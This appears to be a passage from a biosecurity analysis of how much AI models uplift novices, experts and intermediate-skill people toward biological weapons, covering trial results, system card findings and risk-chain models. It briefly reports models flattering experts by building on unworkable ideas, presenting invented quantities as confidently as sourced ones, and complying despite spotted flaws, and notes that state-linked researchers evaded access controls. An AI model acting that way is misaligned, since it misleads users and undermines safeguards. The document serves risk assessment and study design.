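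Novices may also struggle to describe what they see, and sending the AI a photograph could help. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but that comparison wasn't randomised, and people may have uploaded more images because they were struggling. METR says it will take more data to know whether images help.

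A model that reads images well could make it easier to catch mistakes early, provided that it contradicts users when they are wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's evaluators found the company's models often didn't do this. When experts proposed an unworkable idea, the models tended to develop it enthusiastically instead of suggesting an alternative. A novice would be less likely than an expert to realise that the idea was unworkable.

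Relying on the same model for both the plan and the check is also risky. If the model misinterprets the task, it may recommend the wrong step and then classify the result as a success. A physical test that the user can read without help avoids this, but many laboratory results need interpretation. Novices will therefore benefit most where advice is accurate and failure is obvious, and least where they need the model to check whether its own advice worked.

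## How much does AI help people who are already experts?

AI could save experts time on work they already know how to do, fill gaps in their knowledge outside their speciality, or make possible more ambitious projects than they would otherwise have tried. The last of these is the most likely to increase the damage an attack could do (D in the expected-harm sum).

Companies have tested experts almost entirely on written plans. Recent models seem to improve those plans, mostly by filling gaps. The evidence that AI saves time comes from experts' estimates. Nobody appears to have run a controlled trial of whether AI leads experts to attempt more ambitious work, and as of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with experts.

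### OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Outside specialists marked the answers on ten-point scales without knowing who had used AI.

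Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, while students gained 0.25 points. In completeness, experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each arm, the trial could reliably detect only large effects, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more. OpenAI suspects that part of the gain in completeness came from how people recorded their answers, since language models write at length and people searching the web don't note down every detail they find.

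The experts' measured gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', but the two gains aren't directly comparable because OpenAI gave only the experts a version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students also weren't typical undergraduates. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected.

OpenAI found that GPT-4 didn't save experts or students time. But each task took only 20 to 30 minutes, which left little time to save, and GPT-4 couldn't browse the web or run data analysis. Scores for innovation were low with or without AI, perhaps because well-known methods were good enough for the tasks. The trial is weak evidence about GPT-4 and almost no evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

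### Planning trials with Claude

Anthropic has since used a longer and harder planning task to test several versions of Claude. It gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a difficult virus by a published method. Graders scored the plans out of 96 and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

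Anthropic compared the results in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its safety tests of that model.

| Who wrote the plan | Number | Days to complete it | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
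| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | – | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a comparison group of six people who had only the internet. The reported average scores were 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% without it, a ratio of about 1.7. In the Opus 4.5 trial, the AI group reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as its own comparison group of 11.

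The higher ratio doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was more helpful than Mythos Preview, because each ratio depends on a small comparison group and the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over an extra day. The extra day may also explain why they made fewer critical errors than people using the newer Opus 4.6. With about ten people in each group, a few unusually good or bad participants could also explain that difference.

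Nobody produced a plan that would have worked as written. The best one made with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, and ten of the twelve had at least four. Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result was an average below 1.8 critical failures. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin a project, reducing the number from six to four doesn't help someone who follows the plan exactly, but it leaves fewer errors for an expert who can find and fix them in the laboratory. The same improvement could therefore be worth more to a skilled user than to a novice, though Anthropic didn't test this in a laboratory and notes that the work is difficult even for experts.

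Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist in charge. The five plans it wrote alone ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the plans that biologists wrote with its help. A doctorate in biology therefore seems to have added little to what the model could already write, and the trial may have measured the model's knowledge more than how well experts use it.

The participants had doctorates, but they were not necessarily experts in this task, which required specialised knowledge that many biologists lack. The trial is best understood as a test of whether AI can fill gaps in knowledge for scientists working outside their speciality. On paper, AI can fill some of those gaps.

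### Who gets more from the model?

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, to try to get dangerous help from Mythos Preview and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two biology experts gave it a 3, which meant using it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that few experts could provide.

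Several of these specialists independently concluded that the model helps users most with subjects they know least about. One noted that it may seem that way because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field. Kevin Esvelt's experiment, in which trained biologists accepted a model's mistake about an unfamiliar danger, suggests that this is a serious problem. People probably overrate how well AI fills the gaps in their knowledge.

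Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model released to a few vetted partners in June, describes a trial with chemists that seems to point the other way. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better and generally rated its help as moderate, saying it had substituted for expertise they lacked. But Anthropic also found that chemistry testers with more scientific expertise got more out of the model.

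These findings are compatible because someone can gain most from AI in a neighbouring field, where they have questions they can't answer themselves but know enough to check the reply. Mythos 5 presented quantities it had invented as confidently as those it had found in a source, and the testers could tell the difference only by recalculating them. A trained chemist can do that even on an unfamiliar problem. Still, a trial with ten people can't establish how uplift changes with expertise. Anthropic called this group "non-expert" because its members weren't weapons specialists, although they would count as experts in most studies of novices.

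### An exercise in plant biology

The Mythos 5 system card describes an exercise in which Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a person skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility.

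Anthropic says this suggests that Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but every team had the model, so we don't know how large that advantage would have been without it. Six teams are also too few to rule out luck. If the teams had finished in a random order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. Each team's result also depended partly on a partner chosen for their skill with AI, and the generalists may have had better partners.

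Expert graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams had two days. The average estimate implies a 36-fold increase in speed, but nobody timed a team without AI, and people are often poor at estimating the time needed for work they haven't done.

Even if the estimate is right, it applies only to planning, so an expert whose main constraint is laboratory work wouldn't finish the whole project 36 times faster. Suppose the laboratory work took another 250 working days and AI didn't speed it up. Cutting the planning from 72.5 days to 2 would shorten the whole project by about 22%, from 322.5 days to 252. That could still matter to a group worried about police attention, and better planning might prevent some failed experiments.

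### Mythos 5 and well-resourced attackers

Anthropic made its strongest claim about expert uplift when it released Mythos 5. It said that without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expects that the model could speed up expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

At the same time, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for new weapons, although it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that only makes a team's existing specialists more productive doesn't meet it, so a model below the threshold can still help experts significantly.

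No trial has directly tested the claim about well-resourced attackers. The closest was an exercise in which five teams planned a catastrophic attack with Mythos 5. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a similar exercise, ten biologists worked individually with Mythos Preview, and graders considered none of the plans both much improved by AI and likely to succeed. Neither exercise appears to have included a comparison group without AI.

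People who already specialised in biological defence got further. With Mythos Preview's help, they could consistently produce plans that seemed largely feasible. But Anthropic assumes these experts could find a credible route to catastrophic harm without the model, in which case a feasible plan isn't evidence of uplift. It therefore bases its conclusions mainly on the experts' ratings of how much the model contributed.

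Several specialists who tested Mythos 5 said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. They also described weaknesses that would matter to a serious weapons team. The model favoured complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes carried out a request even after identifying a flaw in it. It rarely proposed anything the reviewers considered new, and when it did, they needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work.

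Anthropic's claim is plausible with respect to speed and breadth of knowledge. It is much less certain that the model would change whether a state programme or other well-funded team succeeded, because such a team can hire people to fill many of the same gaps. The model may be most useful to a team that has money and competent scientists but cannot recruit a particular specialist without attracting attention.

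The system cards published since then haven't settled the question. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to attackers who couldn't otherwise make such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might help those who already could. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for new weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that this conclusion rests mostly on exercises in which people judged the model's strategy, ideas and technical guidance to be inadequate. These are the right qualities to examine, but small panels of experts may disagree about them, and a different panel could reach a different conclusion about a model near the threshold.

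Skilled people are already seeking this kind of help. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which makes viruses more capable in order to study them. Anthropic said the cases didn't show that Claude was contributing to an imminent threat. It was more concerned that researchers associated with hostile states could routinely get around its access controls. The researchers in these cases may have had legitimate aims, and we don't know how much the models helped them.

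### More ambitious projects and biological design models

A successful AI-assisted design doesn't by itself show that AI made the project possible. Researchers would also need to know what the expert would have attempted without AI.

The most likely examples of expert uplift involve biological design models. Unlike a chatbot, a design model typically takes a technical specification or biological data and returns candidate designs or predictions. Until recently, the user needed to know how to run the software, set a sensible goal, choose among the results and test them in a laboratory, so a novice could do very little with the output, while an expert could examine many more possibilities than before. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any found in nature. The team's own knowledge presumably mattered a great deal, and nobody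 has measured how far the team would have got with older methods.

General-purpose models are now good at some of the same work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a short design problem that the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 people with skills in both biology and machine learning. On average, the model's best designs beat those of at least three-quarters of the people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. Mythos 5 also outperformed a simple application of a specialised protein model at predicting which versions of a harmless virus shell, used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly.

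In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Mythos Preview worked on 15 protein targets with little human involvement. When it worked on one target at a time, 35.1% of its designs were hits. Anthropic expects expert protein designers would get better results by guiding the model, but it didn't test this.

We know that a model can do some design work as well as specialists, but not how much better specialists become when they use it. The gain could be small if the model already does nearly all the useful work, or large if experts are better at choosing goals and rejecting bad designs, as Anthropic assumes. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents that can run the specialised tools could help experts test far more designs.

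### Do experts benefit first?

Some biosecurity writers expect experts to benefit from AI before novices do, and argue that companies should measure expert uplift as an early warning. An unreliable model may already be useful to an expert, while a novice needs one that makes fewer mistakes and requires less guidance. Companies that strengthen their safeguards only after a novice succeeds in a trial may therefore act years too late.

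Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. The company says that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, often over repeated attempts, and that performance falls quickly when the user guides the model poorly. Experts also gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 trial, but this is weak evidence because the students had a more restricted model.

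Experts probably gain little from basic instruction because they already know much of what a model can tell them. A virologist doesn't need a chatbot to explain a technique she uses every week. This is the usual reason for thinking that experts have the least to gain from AI, but it is less convincing for other kinds of help. According to Anthropic, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year on one test of virology troubleshooting, even though the experts were answering questions in their own specialities. AI can also save experts time on tasks they already know how to do, such as reading the literature.

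National security specialists still tend to worry more about less-skilled people. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 specialists, in which 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. Respondents saw AI's main danger as lowering the barrier for less-skilled attackers and states. However, someone could consider this the greater threat and still accept that experts will benefit first.

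The early-warning argument also works only if expert uplift predicts novice uplift, and it might not. AI could save experts weeks of reading without getting a novice through the laboratory work. An expert trial would then correctly show uplift for experts but raise a false alarm about novices. AI could also help novices without helping experts. In Active Site's trial, AI's clearest benefit was in growing cells, a routine skill for many laboratory biologists. A trial with those biologists would probably have found little or no improvement, and so given no warning that beginners were getting better at it.

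Expert trials are therefore most useful for learning about experts. They could also give some warning about novices, but only for abilities that both groups need and lack. Companies would have to test novices separately to check whether the warning was right.

### Why experts are hard to study

Experts are hard to study because they are scarce and expensive, and especially because they differ so much from one another. A researcher two years past a doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory are both experts, yet one may take three times as long as the other to finish the same task. In a small trial with two separate groups, random assignment could easily put more of the fastest people in one group. The researchers might then mistake that imbalance for an effect of AI, or miss a real effect.

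Choosing a task is also difficult. Experts may do an easy task almost perfectly without help, which leaves little room for improvement. A task hard enough to challenge them may take months, and if it closely resembles weapons work, the results could be dangerous. Many scientists also use AI every day, so taking it away could slow them down by disrupting their habits, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

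A crossover trial controls for differences between people by comparing each person with themselves. Each expert does one task with AI and another, equally difficult task without it. Half start with AI and half without, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. The researchers then calculate how much better or faster each person was with AI and average the results. Scale AI and SecureBio used a similar approach, having their ten novices alternate between working with and without AI.

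A crossover trial can need far fewer people than a trial with two separate groups. If r is the share of the variation in results that comes from lasting differences between people, the two-group trial needs about 2 / (1 − r) times as many participants to be equally precise. The 2 comes from each person in a crossover trial supplying a result for both conditions, and the 1 − r comes from comparing people with themselves, which cancels out lasting differences. If r is 0.5, a crossover trial needs about a quarter as many people. If r is 0.8, which is plausible for a very mixed group of experts, it needs about a tenth as many, so 20 people could give the same precision as 200.

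The formula assumes that AI helps everyone by about the same amount. If it helps some experts a lot and others not at all, the researchers will need more people, and the average effect may not describe anyone well. They could help address this by recruiting people with similar experience or by analysing junior and senior scientists separately.

A more serious problem is that people remember what they have learned. In a drug trial, researchers can often wait for the first treatment to leave the body before starting the second, but they can't make an expert forget a better method learned from AI. If the expert uses that method in a second round without AI, their results will improve and the model will seem less useful than it was. Using tasks that require different knowledge reduces the problem, but the more the tasks differ, the harder it is to make them equally difficult. Researchers can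 also analyze only the first round, but they then lose most of the advantage of having each expert work both with and without AI.

A wet-lab version is feasible. Experienced scientists could carry out two harmless procedures that each take a few weeks, one with AI and one without, while researchers recorded how long each took and how many attempts failed. This would directly measure time saved, which the planning exercises do not. If each procedure fell partly outside the scientist's speciality, the trial could also test whether AI fills gaps in expertise during lab work as well as in planning.

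An experiment in which researchers choose the tasks wouldn't show whether AI makes experts more ambitious. To test that, researchers could offer a range of harmless projects, from routine to very difficult, and let each scientist choose one with AI available and one without. If scientists chose harder projects when they had AI and completed them as often as the easier ones, that would be good evidence that AI had extended what they could do. If they chose harder projects and failed, AI would have raised their confidence more than their ability.

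## Do people with some training gain the most?

People with some relevant training may gain more from AI than novices or experts do. This group includes science graduates who have rarely worked in a laboratory, technicians who follow procedures that someone else designed, and specialists working outside their own field, as Seiichi Endo was when he worked on bacteria for Aum Shinrikyo.

People with some training may gain the most from a model because they have more to learn from it than experts do and are better than novices at asking the right questions and spotting wrong answers. A technician who has grown cells for years may need help planning an experiment, but will probably notice if the model's advice about the cells makes no sense. There are also a lot of these people. By Righetti's estimates, STEM graduates outnumber wet-lab biology PhDs by more than 100 to 1.

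This is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it, and it may be true only of some tasks and some generations of models.

### An invented example

Suppose a person's gain from AI equals their room to improve multiplied by their ability to use advice. Room to improve is their chance of failing without AI, and ability to use advice is the share of that chance that AI removes. All the numbers below are invented.

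| | Room to improve | Ability to use advice | Gain | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 10% | 19% |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 50% | 80% |
| Expert | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 90% | 99% |

The intermediate person gains more than three times as much as the novice or the expert, who gain the same amount. The novice gains less because they can't use most of the advice, and the expert gains less because they don't need it.

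Even with these numbers, who gains most depends on the measure. The novice's success rate rises the most as a ratio, to 1.9 times its earlier level, compared with 1.6 times for the intermediate person and 1.1 times for the expert. The expert's failure rate falls by the largest proportion, 90%, compared with 60% for the intermediate person and 10% for the novice. The expected-harm sum depends on the gain in percentage points, because a group's extra harm is the rise in p multiplied by the other terms.

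People with intermediate skill could gain the most percentage points even if everyone used advice equally well. Suppose AI doubled everyone's odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 5% chance would rise to about 10%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 95% chance to 97%. So if a trial found that intermediate people gained the most percentage points, that alone wouldn't show that their better judgement was the reason.

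### How the peak moves

In this example, making models easier to use helps novices most, because they leave the most advice unused. The next table gives everyone the same room to improve and varies only their ability to use the model's advice.

| | Novice | Intermediate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to use | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Easier | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
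| Very easy | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

Novices gain more than the intermediate group once they can use more than five-ninths (0.5 ÷ 0.9) as much of the advice as that group can, even if they are still worse at judging it.

We can also treat skill as a continuous scale. Let s be a person's chance of success without AI, and let e be the share of AI advice that a complete beginner can use. If a person can use a share s of the remaining advice, the gain from AI is (1 − s) × (e + (1 − e)s), which is largest at s = (1 − 2e) / (2 − 2e). When e is 0, the person who gains most has a 50% chance of success without AI. When e is 0.25, that chance is 33%. When e is 0.5 or higher, complete beginners gain most.

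*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) uses a formal model of office work in which AI makes up a fixed share of what each worker doesn't know, so the least knowledgeable workers gain the most. The paper also notes that workers can't verify answers to problems beyond their own knowledge. If this makes weaker workers waste more of the help, the share is no longer fixed, and the largest gains can shift towards workers with a moderate amount of knowledge.

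A harder project shifts the largest gain towards experts. Suppose the chance of failing without AI is nearly 1 for the novice, 0.95 for the intermediate person and 0.8 for the expert. With the original abilities to use advice, the gains are about 0.10, 0.57 and 0.72. Intermediate people therefore gain the most only when the task challenges them but doesn't challenge experts very much, and when using the advice takes some judgement.

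The example also can't show a loss, because it calculates the gain by multiplying two positive numbers. But a person who trusts bad advice from AI may do worse than they would have alone.

### What the uplift trials say about experience

By mid-2026, nobody appeared to have published a wet-lab trial of people with intermediate skills. The closest evidence comes from differences in experience among Active Site's novices, and it doesn't support the idea that people with some training gain the most. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect on growing cells depended on prior biology experience. For each standard deviation of extra experience, AI's effect on the odds of success was about a third smaller. The 95% confidence interval ran from two-thirds smaller to a third larger, so experience could have either weakened or strengthened AI's effect.

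The test also included only people at the bottom of the skill range. Even without AI, people who scored higher for experience were not detectably more likely to succeed, so the scores may not have measured the skills the task required.

A comparison between tasks is more favourable to the argument. The invented example depends on a person's chance of success at the particular task, whatever their general education. By that standard, Active Site's participants were in the middle of the range for growing cells, since 55% succeeded without AI. AI raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points. On the other four tasks, the success rate without AI was either 78% or below 20%, and the difference with AI ranged from a 3-point fall to a 6-point rise.

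We would expect this pattern if people in the middle gained most, but it's weak evidence. Each of these differences could be due to chance, and the models gave better advice about growing cells than about assembling DNA. Doubling everyone's odds would also produce much the same pattern.

The planning studies don't answer this question either. Biologists with doctorates wrote better plans outside their speciality when they had Claude Mythos Preview, but nobody gave novices the same task and model. OpenAI's 2024 trial included both students and experts, and the experts appeared to gain more. Kevin Esvelt's trained biologists accepted a model's mistake about an unfamiliar danger, so some people with partial training may have less of the crucial judgement than the argument assumes.

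### Who gains most in ordinary work?

Researchers have compared skill groups much more often in ordinary jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study of customer support in which the weakest fifth of workers became 35% more productive with AI and the strongest fifth gained nothing. The paper's explanation is that AI can produce a decent answer for anyone who asks, which most helps people whose own answers would have been worse.

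*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found a similar result for job applications. An AI writing tool improved cover letters most for people who had previously written generic ones. In both cases the model's text is nearly the finished product, so a weak worker can benefit by handing it in, whereas a person following laboratory advice still has to do the laboratory work.

Studies like these can exaggerate how much more the weakest workers gain from each use of AI, because those workers may also use it more often. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, the usage rate was 39.3% among the fifth of customer-service agents with the lowest earlier ratings and 18.3% among the fifth with the highest. If each use had helped everyone equally, the weakest agents would still have gained about twice as much from having access. A determined attacker would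 presumably use AI whenever it seemed helpful, so the gain from each use is more relevant to misuse.

The weakest customer-support workers also weren't novices in the sense that matters for weapons, because a company had hired them to do the job. Their skill was probably somewhere in the middle of the general population's, so their large gain doesn't show whether a complete beginner would have gained more or less.

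A 2024 study by Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern among small businesses in Kenya, where stronger business owners gained from AI advice and weaker ones lost. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) puts the gain at 15% of revenue for the top quarter. An owner must choose which advice to follow and then carry it out, and the result may take months to appear. In these respects, running a business resembles a long laboratory project more than answering a customer's question does.

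The type of task may explain much of the disagreement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that weaker performers often gain more, but that gaps between workers can persist or widen when a task is ambiguous or calls for judgement. Ambiguity seems to matter more than complexity, so a novice with AI may do better on a complicated task with clear instructions than on a short one where it's unclear what counts as a good result.

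An experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, came closer to testing the argument about intermediate skill. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of employees who each outlined and then wrote an article, some with AI and some without. The specialists were web analysts who regularly wrote articles for the company's website. The second group was marketing staff, who did related work, and the third was data scientists and software developers.

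With AI, the web analysts, marketing staff and technology staff produced outlines of similar quality. The marketing staff also matched the web analysts at writing the article, but the technology staff did not. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains that the technology staff often made the AI's drafts worse by cutting material that looked like unnecessary marketing, because they didn't know what it was for. They were good at using AI tools, so the problem was that they didn't know enough about the subject.

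If the same is true in biology, a specialist working outside their field could gain a lot or very little, depending on how far outside it they are. A virologist working with bacteria would be more like IG's marketing staff, and a physicist more like its software developers. A category such as "STEM graduate" includes both.

The IG experiment is limited evidence. It involved 78 employees, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an 'expertise wall'*. If the researchers split them evenly across three occupations, with and without AI, each of the six groups had 13 people, too few to show that two groups performed equally well. Candelon and Bojinov also emphasise how well each group did with AI rather than how much it improved, so the technology staff could have gained the most and still finished last.

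### The changing results for programmers

METR's studies of experienced programmers show how quickly results like these can go out of date. In early 2025, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They were working on their own projects, so they had less room to improve than most programmers would. The slowdown fits the argument that experts gain little, though the invented example doesn't allow for AI making anyone worse.

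METR (2026) reported a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). AI may have gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up within about a year, but neither new result is statistically significant.

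METR considers the follow-up very weak evidence about the size of any change. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Neither study included beginners, so they can't show whether experts gained more or less than anyone else.

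Most of the evidence from ordinary work involves older models, and we shouldn't apply its percentages to current models or to biology. The differences between tasks are more likely to last. Weaker workers gained most where the AI's output was nearly the finished product, while people with relevant knowledge had an advantage where they had to judge and adapt it. Laboratory work usually requires this judgment and adaptation, which moderately supports the argument that intermediate-skill actors gain the most. The argument is weaker for written plans, where a novice can copy more of the model's output.

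### A trial with three skill groups

To test this directly, researchers would recruit novices, people with intermediate skills and experts, and give them all the same harmless laboratory tasks. Within each skill group, they would randomly assign half to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and AI. They would then compare how much AI improved performance in each skill group. A trial that compared only how well people did with AI would not show which group gained the most from it.

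Researchers should sort people with a short practical test, because a degree is a poor measure of laboratory skill. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a study of learning that similarly sorted people by an exam before randomly assigning them to use AI or not. However, the people with AI could use only ChatGPT, while the others could use anything except AI. That design compares AI with other resources, so it doesn't measure uplift.

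Finding one task that suits every skill level is hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that very few people can finish without AI, because otherwise there is little room to detect uplift. But a task that hard for novices may be easy for experts, and one that challenges experts may be impossible for novices even with AI. The same paper suggests dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. If the segments ranged from routine to very difficult, some would suit each skill group, and researchers could see whether difficulty affects which group gains the most.

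If the success rates in the first table were correct, the trial would need about 156 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 940 in all, for a 90% chance of detecting the difference between the intermediate group's 30-point gain and the novices' 9-point gain. That is about six times as many as Active Site recruited, and about 310 of them would be experts. If the gains were half as large, the trial would need roughly four times as many people. Recording how far each person gets, as Active Site did, would provide more information than counting only those who finish. A crossover trial would need fewer people, but novices learn so much in their first few weeks that the second round would be hard to interpret.

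METR's experience suggests that experts who rely on AI may refuse to join a trial that could take it away, while novices don't have that habit to give up. The experts who did take part would then be the ones who gain least from AI, so the intermediate group could appear to gain more than experts even if it doesn't. METR is considering shorter, more intensive studies with higher pay, which could also help with this problem. Assigning tasks in advance would at least stop participants from holding back the tasks they most want to do with AI.

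Researchers should also measure judgement directly. Before the laboratory work, they could show all participants the same AI answers about harmless procedures, some of them wrong, and ask which they would follow. If people who spotted more errors gained more from AI than others with the same practical skill, that would support the idea that judgement helps explain why people with some training gain the most. If judgement made no difference, larger gains in this group would more likely be due to their starting level.

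Some of the novices with AI could also receive extra help, such as an assistant that asks for missing details and requests a photograph at each stage. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* describes a similar plan to give novices different kinds of support. If that help raised novices' gain above the intermediate group's, the intermediate group's larger gain without it would be mostly due to current models being hard to use, and developers could remove that advantage by improving the interface alone.

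## Do many weak attackers add up to more harm than a few strong ones?

Many weak attackers can cause more harm than a few strong ones, but only if there are enough of them to offset their lower chance of success and any difference in how likely each is to try. In Luca Righetti's model for GovAI, people with doctorates in wet-lab biology account for about 70% of the current risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI became a very good laboratory coach, science graduates would account for about 60% of the risk. The 70% figure depends heavily on the assumption that people with doctorates are ten times as likely as science graduates to try.

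### The head-count argument

The simplest reason to worry about novices is their number. The United States has roughly 300 million people, of whom about 200,000 have biology doctorates. If the same small share of each group wants to cause mass harm, there are 1,500 such novices for every such expert. Novices would then carry out most of the successful attacks if their chance of success were more than 1/1,500 of an expert's. If an expert had a 50% chance, that threshold would be about 1 in 3,000.

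We can make the same comparison with the terms of the expected-harm sum by multiplying the number of novices per expert by novices' intent and chance of success, each relative to experts'. A result above 1 means novices account for more successful attacks. If experts were ten times as likely to want mass harm, there would be 150 novices with intent per expert with intent, instead of 1,500. Novices would then need at least 1/150 of an expert's chance of success to account for as many successful attacks.

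The argument doesn't show that novices have even a 1 in 3,000 chance of success. They would need to get many things right in a row, so their chance could easily be lower.

### Long projects favour strong attackers

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a "risk chain" of N independent steps that the attacker must pass. Attackers differ in "power", meaning their skill and resources. In the model, power follows a power law, so weak attackers are very common and strong ones very rare. The chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve. It is low for weak attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones.

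According to *Who Should We Fear More*, an attack would probably come from a powerful attacker, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified version, with formulas chosen for convenience, shows why. Suppose someone with ten times as much power is 100 times rarer, and a person with power x passes each step with probability x / (1 + x). If an attack with N steps succeeds, the most likely culprit is someone who passes each step with probability 1 − 2/N. With ten steps, that probability is 80%, which means a strong attacker. With four steps it is 50%, and with two steps the weakest attackers are the most likely culprits.

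The effect is easier to see with only two kinds of attacker. Suppose an expert has a 0.9 chance of passing each step, a novice has a 0.3 chance, and there are 100 novices for every expert.

| Steps | Expert's chance | Each novice's chance | Expert's advantage | Successes by 100 novices for each success by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 9% | 9-fold | 11 |
| 3 | 73% | 2.7% | 27-fold | 3.7 |
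| 4 | 66% | 0.8% | 81-fold | 1.2 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.24% | 243-fold | 0.4 |

The expert is three times as likely as a novice to pass each step, so the expert's advantage triples with every step added. A hundred novices would be expected to carry out more successful attacks than one expert if an attack takes four steps, but not if it takes five. With 1,500 novices per expert, the novices would be expected to have more successes for attacks of up to six steps.

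AI could therefore change who poses the greater risk without making novices nearly as good as experts. If it did one of the five steps for everyone, the 100 novices together would succeed slightly more often than the expert. If it instead raised a novice's chance at each step from 0.3 to 0.45, the expert's advantage over a single novice would fall from 243-fold to 32-fold, and the 100 novices together would succeed about three times as often as the expert.

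The example treats all novices as identical, which makes them look weaker as a group than they probably are. Suppose a tenth of them are as capable as the expert, and the rest are weak enough to keep the average chance of success at 0.3 per step. The average chance of completing all five steps is then about 6%, not 0.24%, and nearly all the successes come from that tenth. Active Site's trial gives some reason to expect ability to be this uneven, because the same few participants tended to succeed at several tasks.

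It also means that the head-count argument and the risk chain can both be right. Sandberg and Nelson sort attackers by power, whereas the head count sorts them by whether they have a doctorate. If the typical successful attacker were a talented person without a doctorate, that person would be a strong attacker in Sandberg and Nelson's scheme but a novice in the head count.

### What if one step is far harder than the rest?

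Sandberg and Nelson find that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers. Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is so much harder than the others that it rules out weak attackers altogether.

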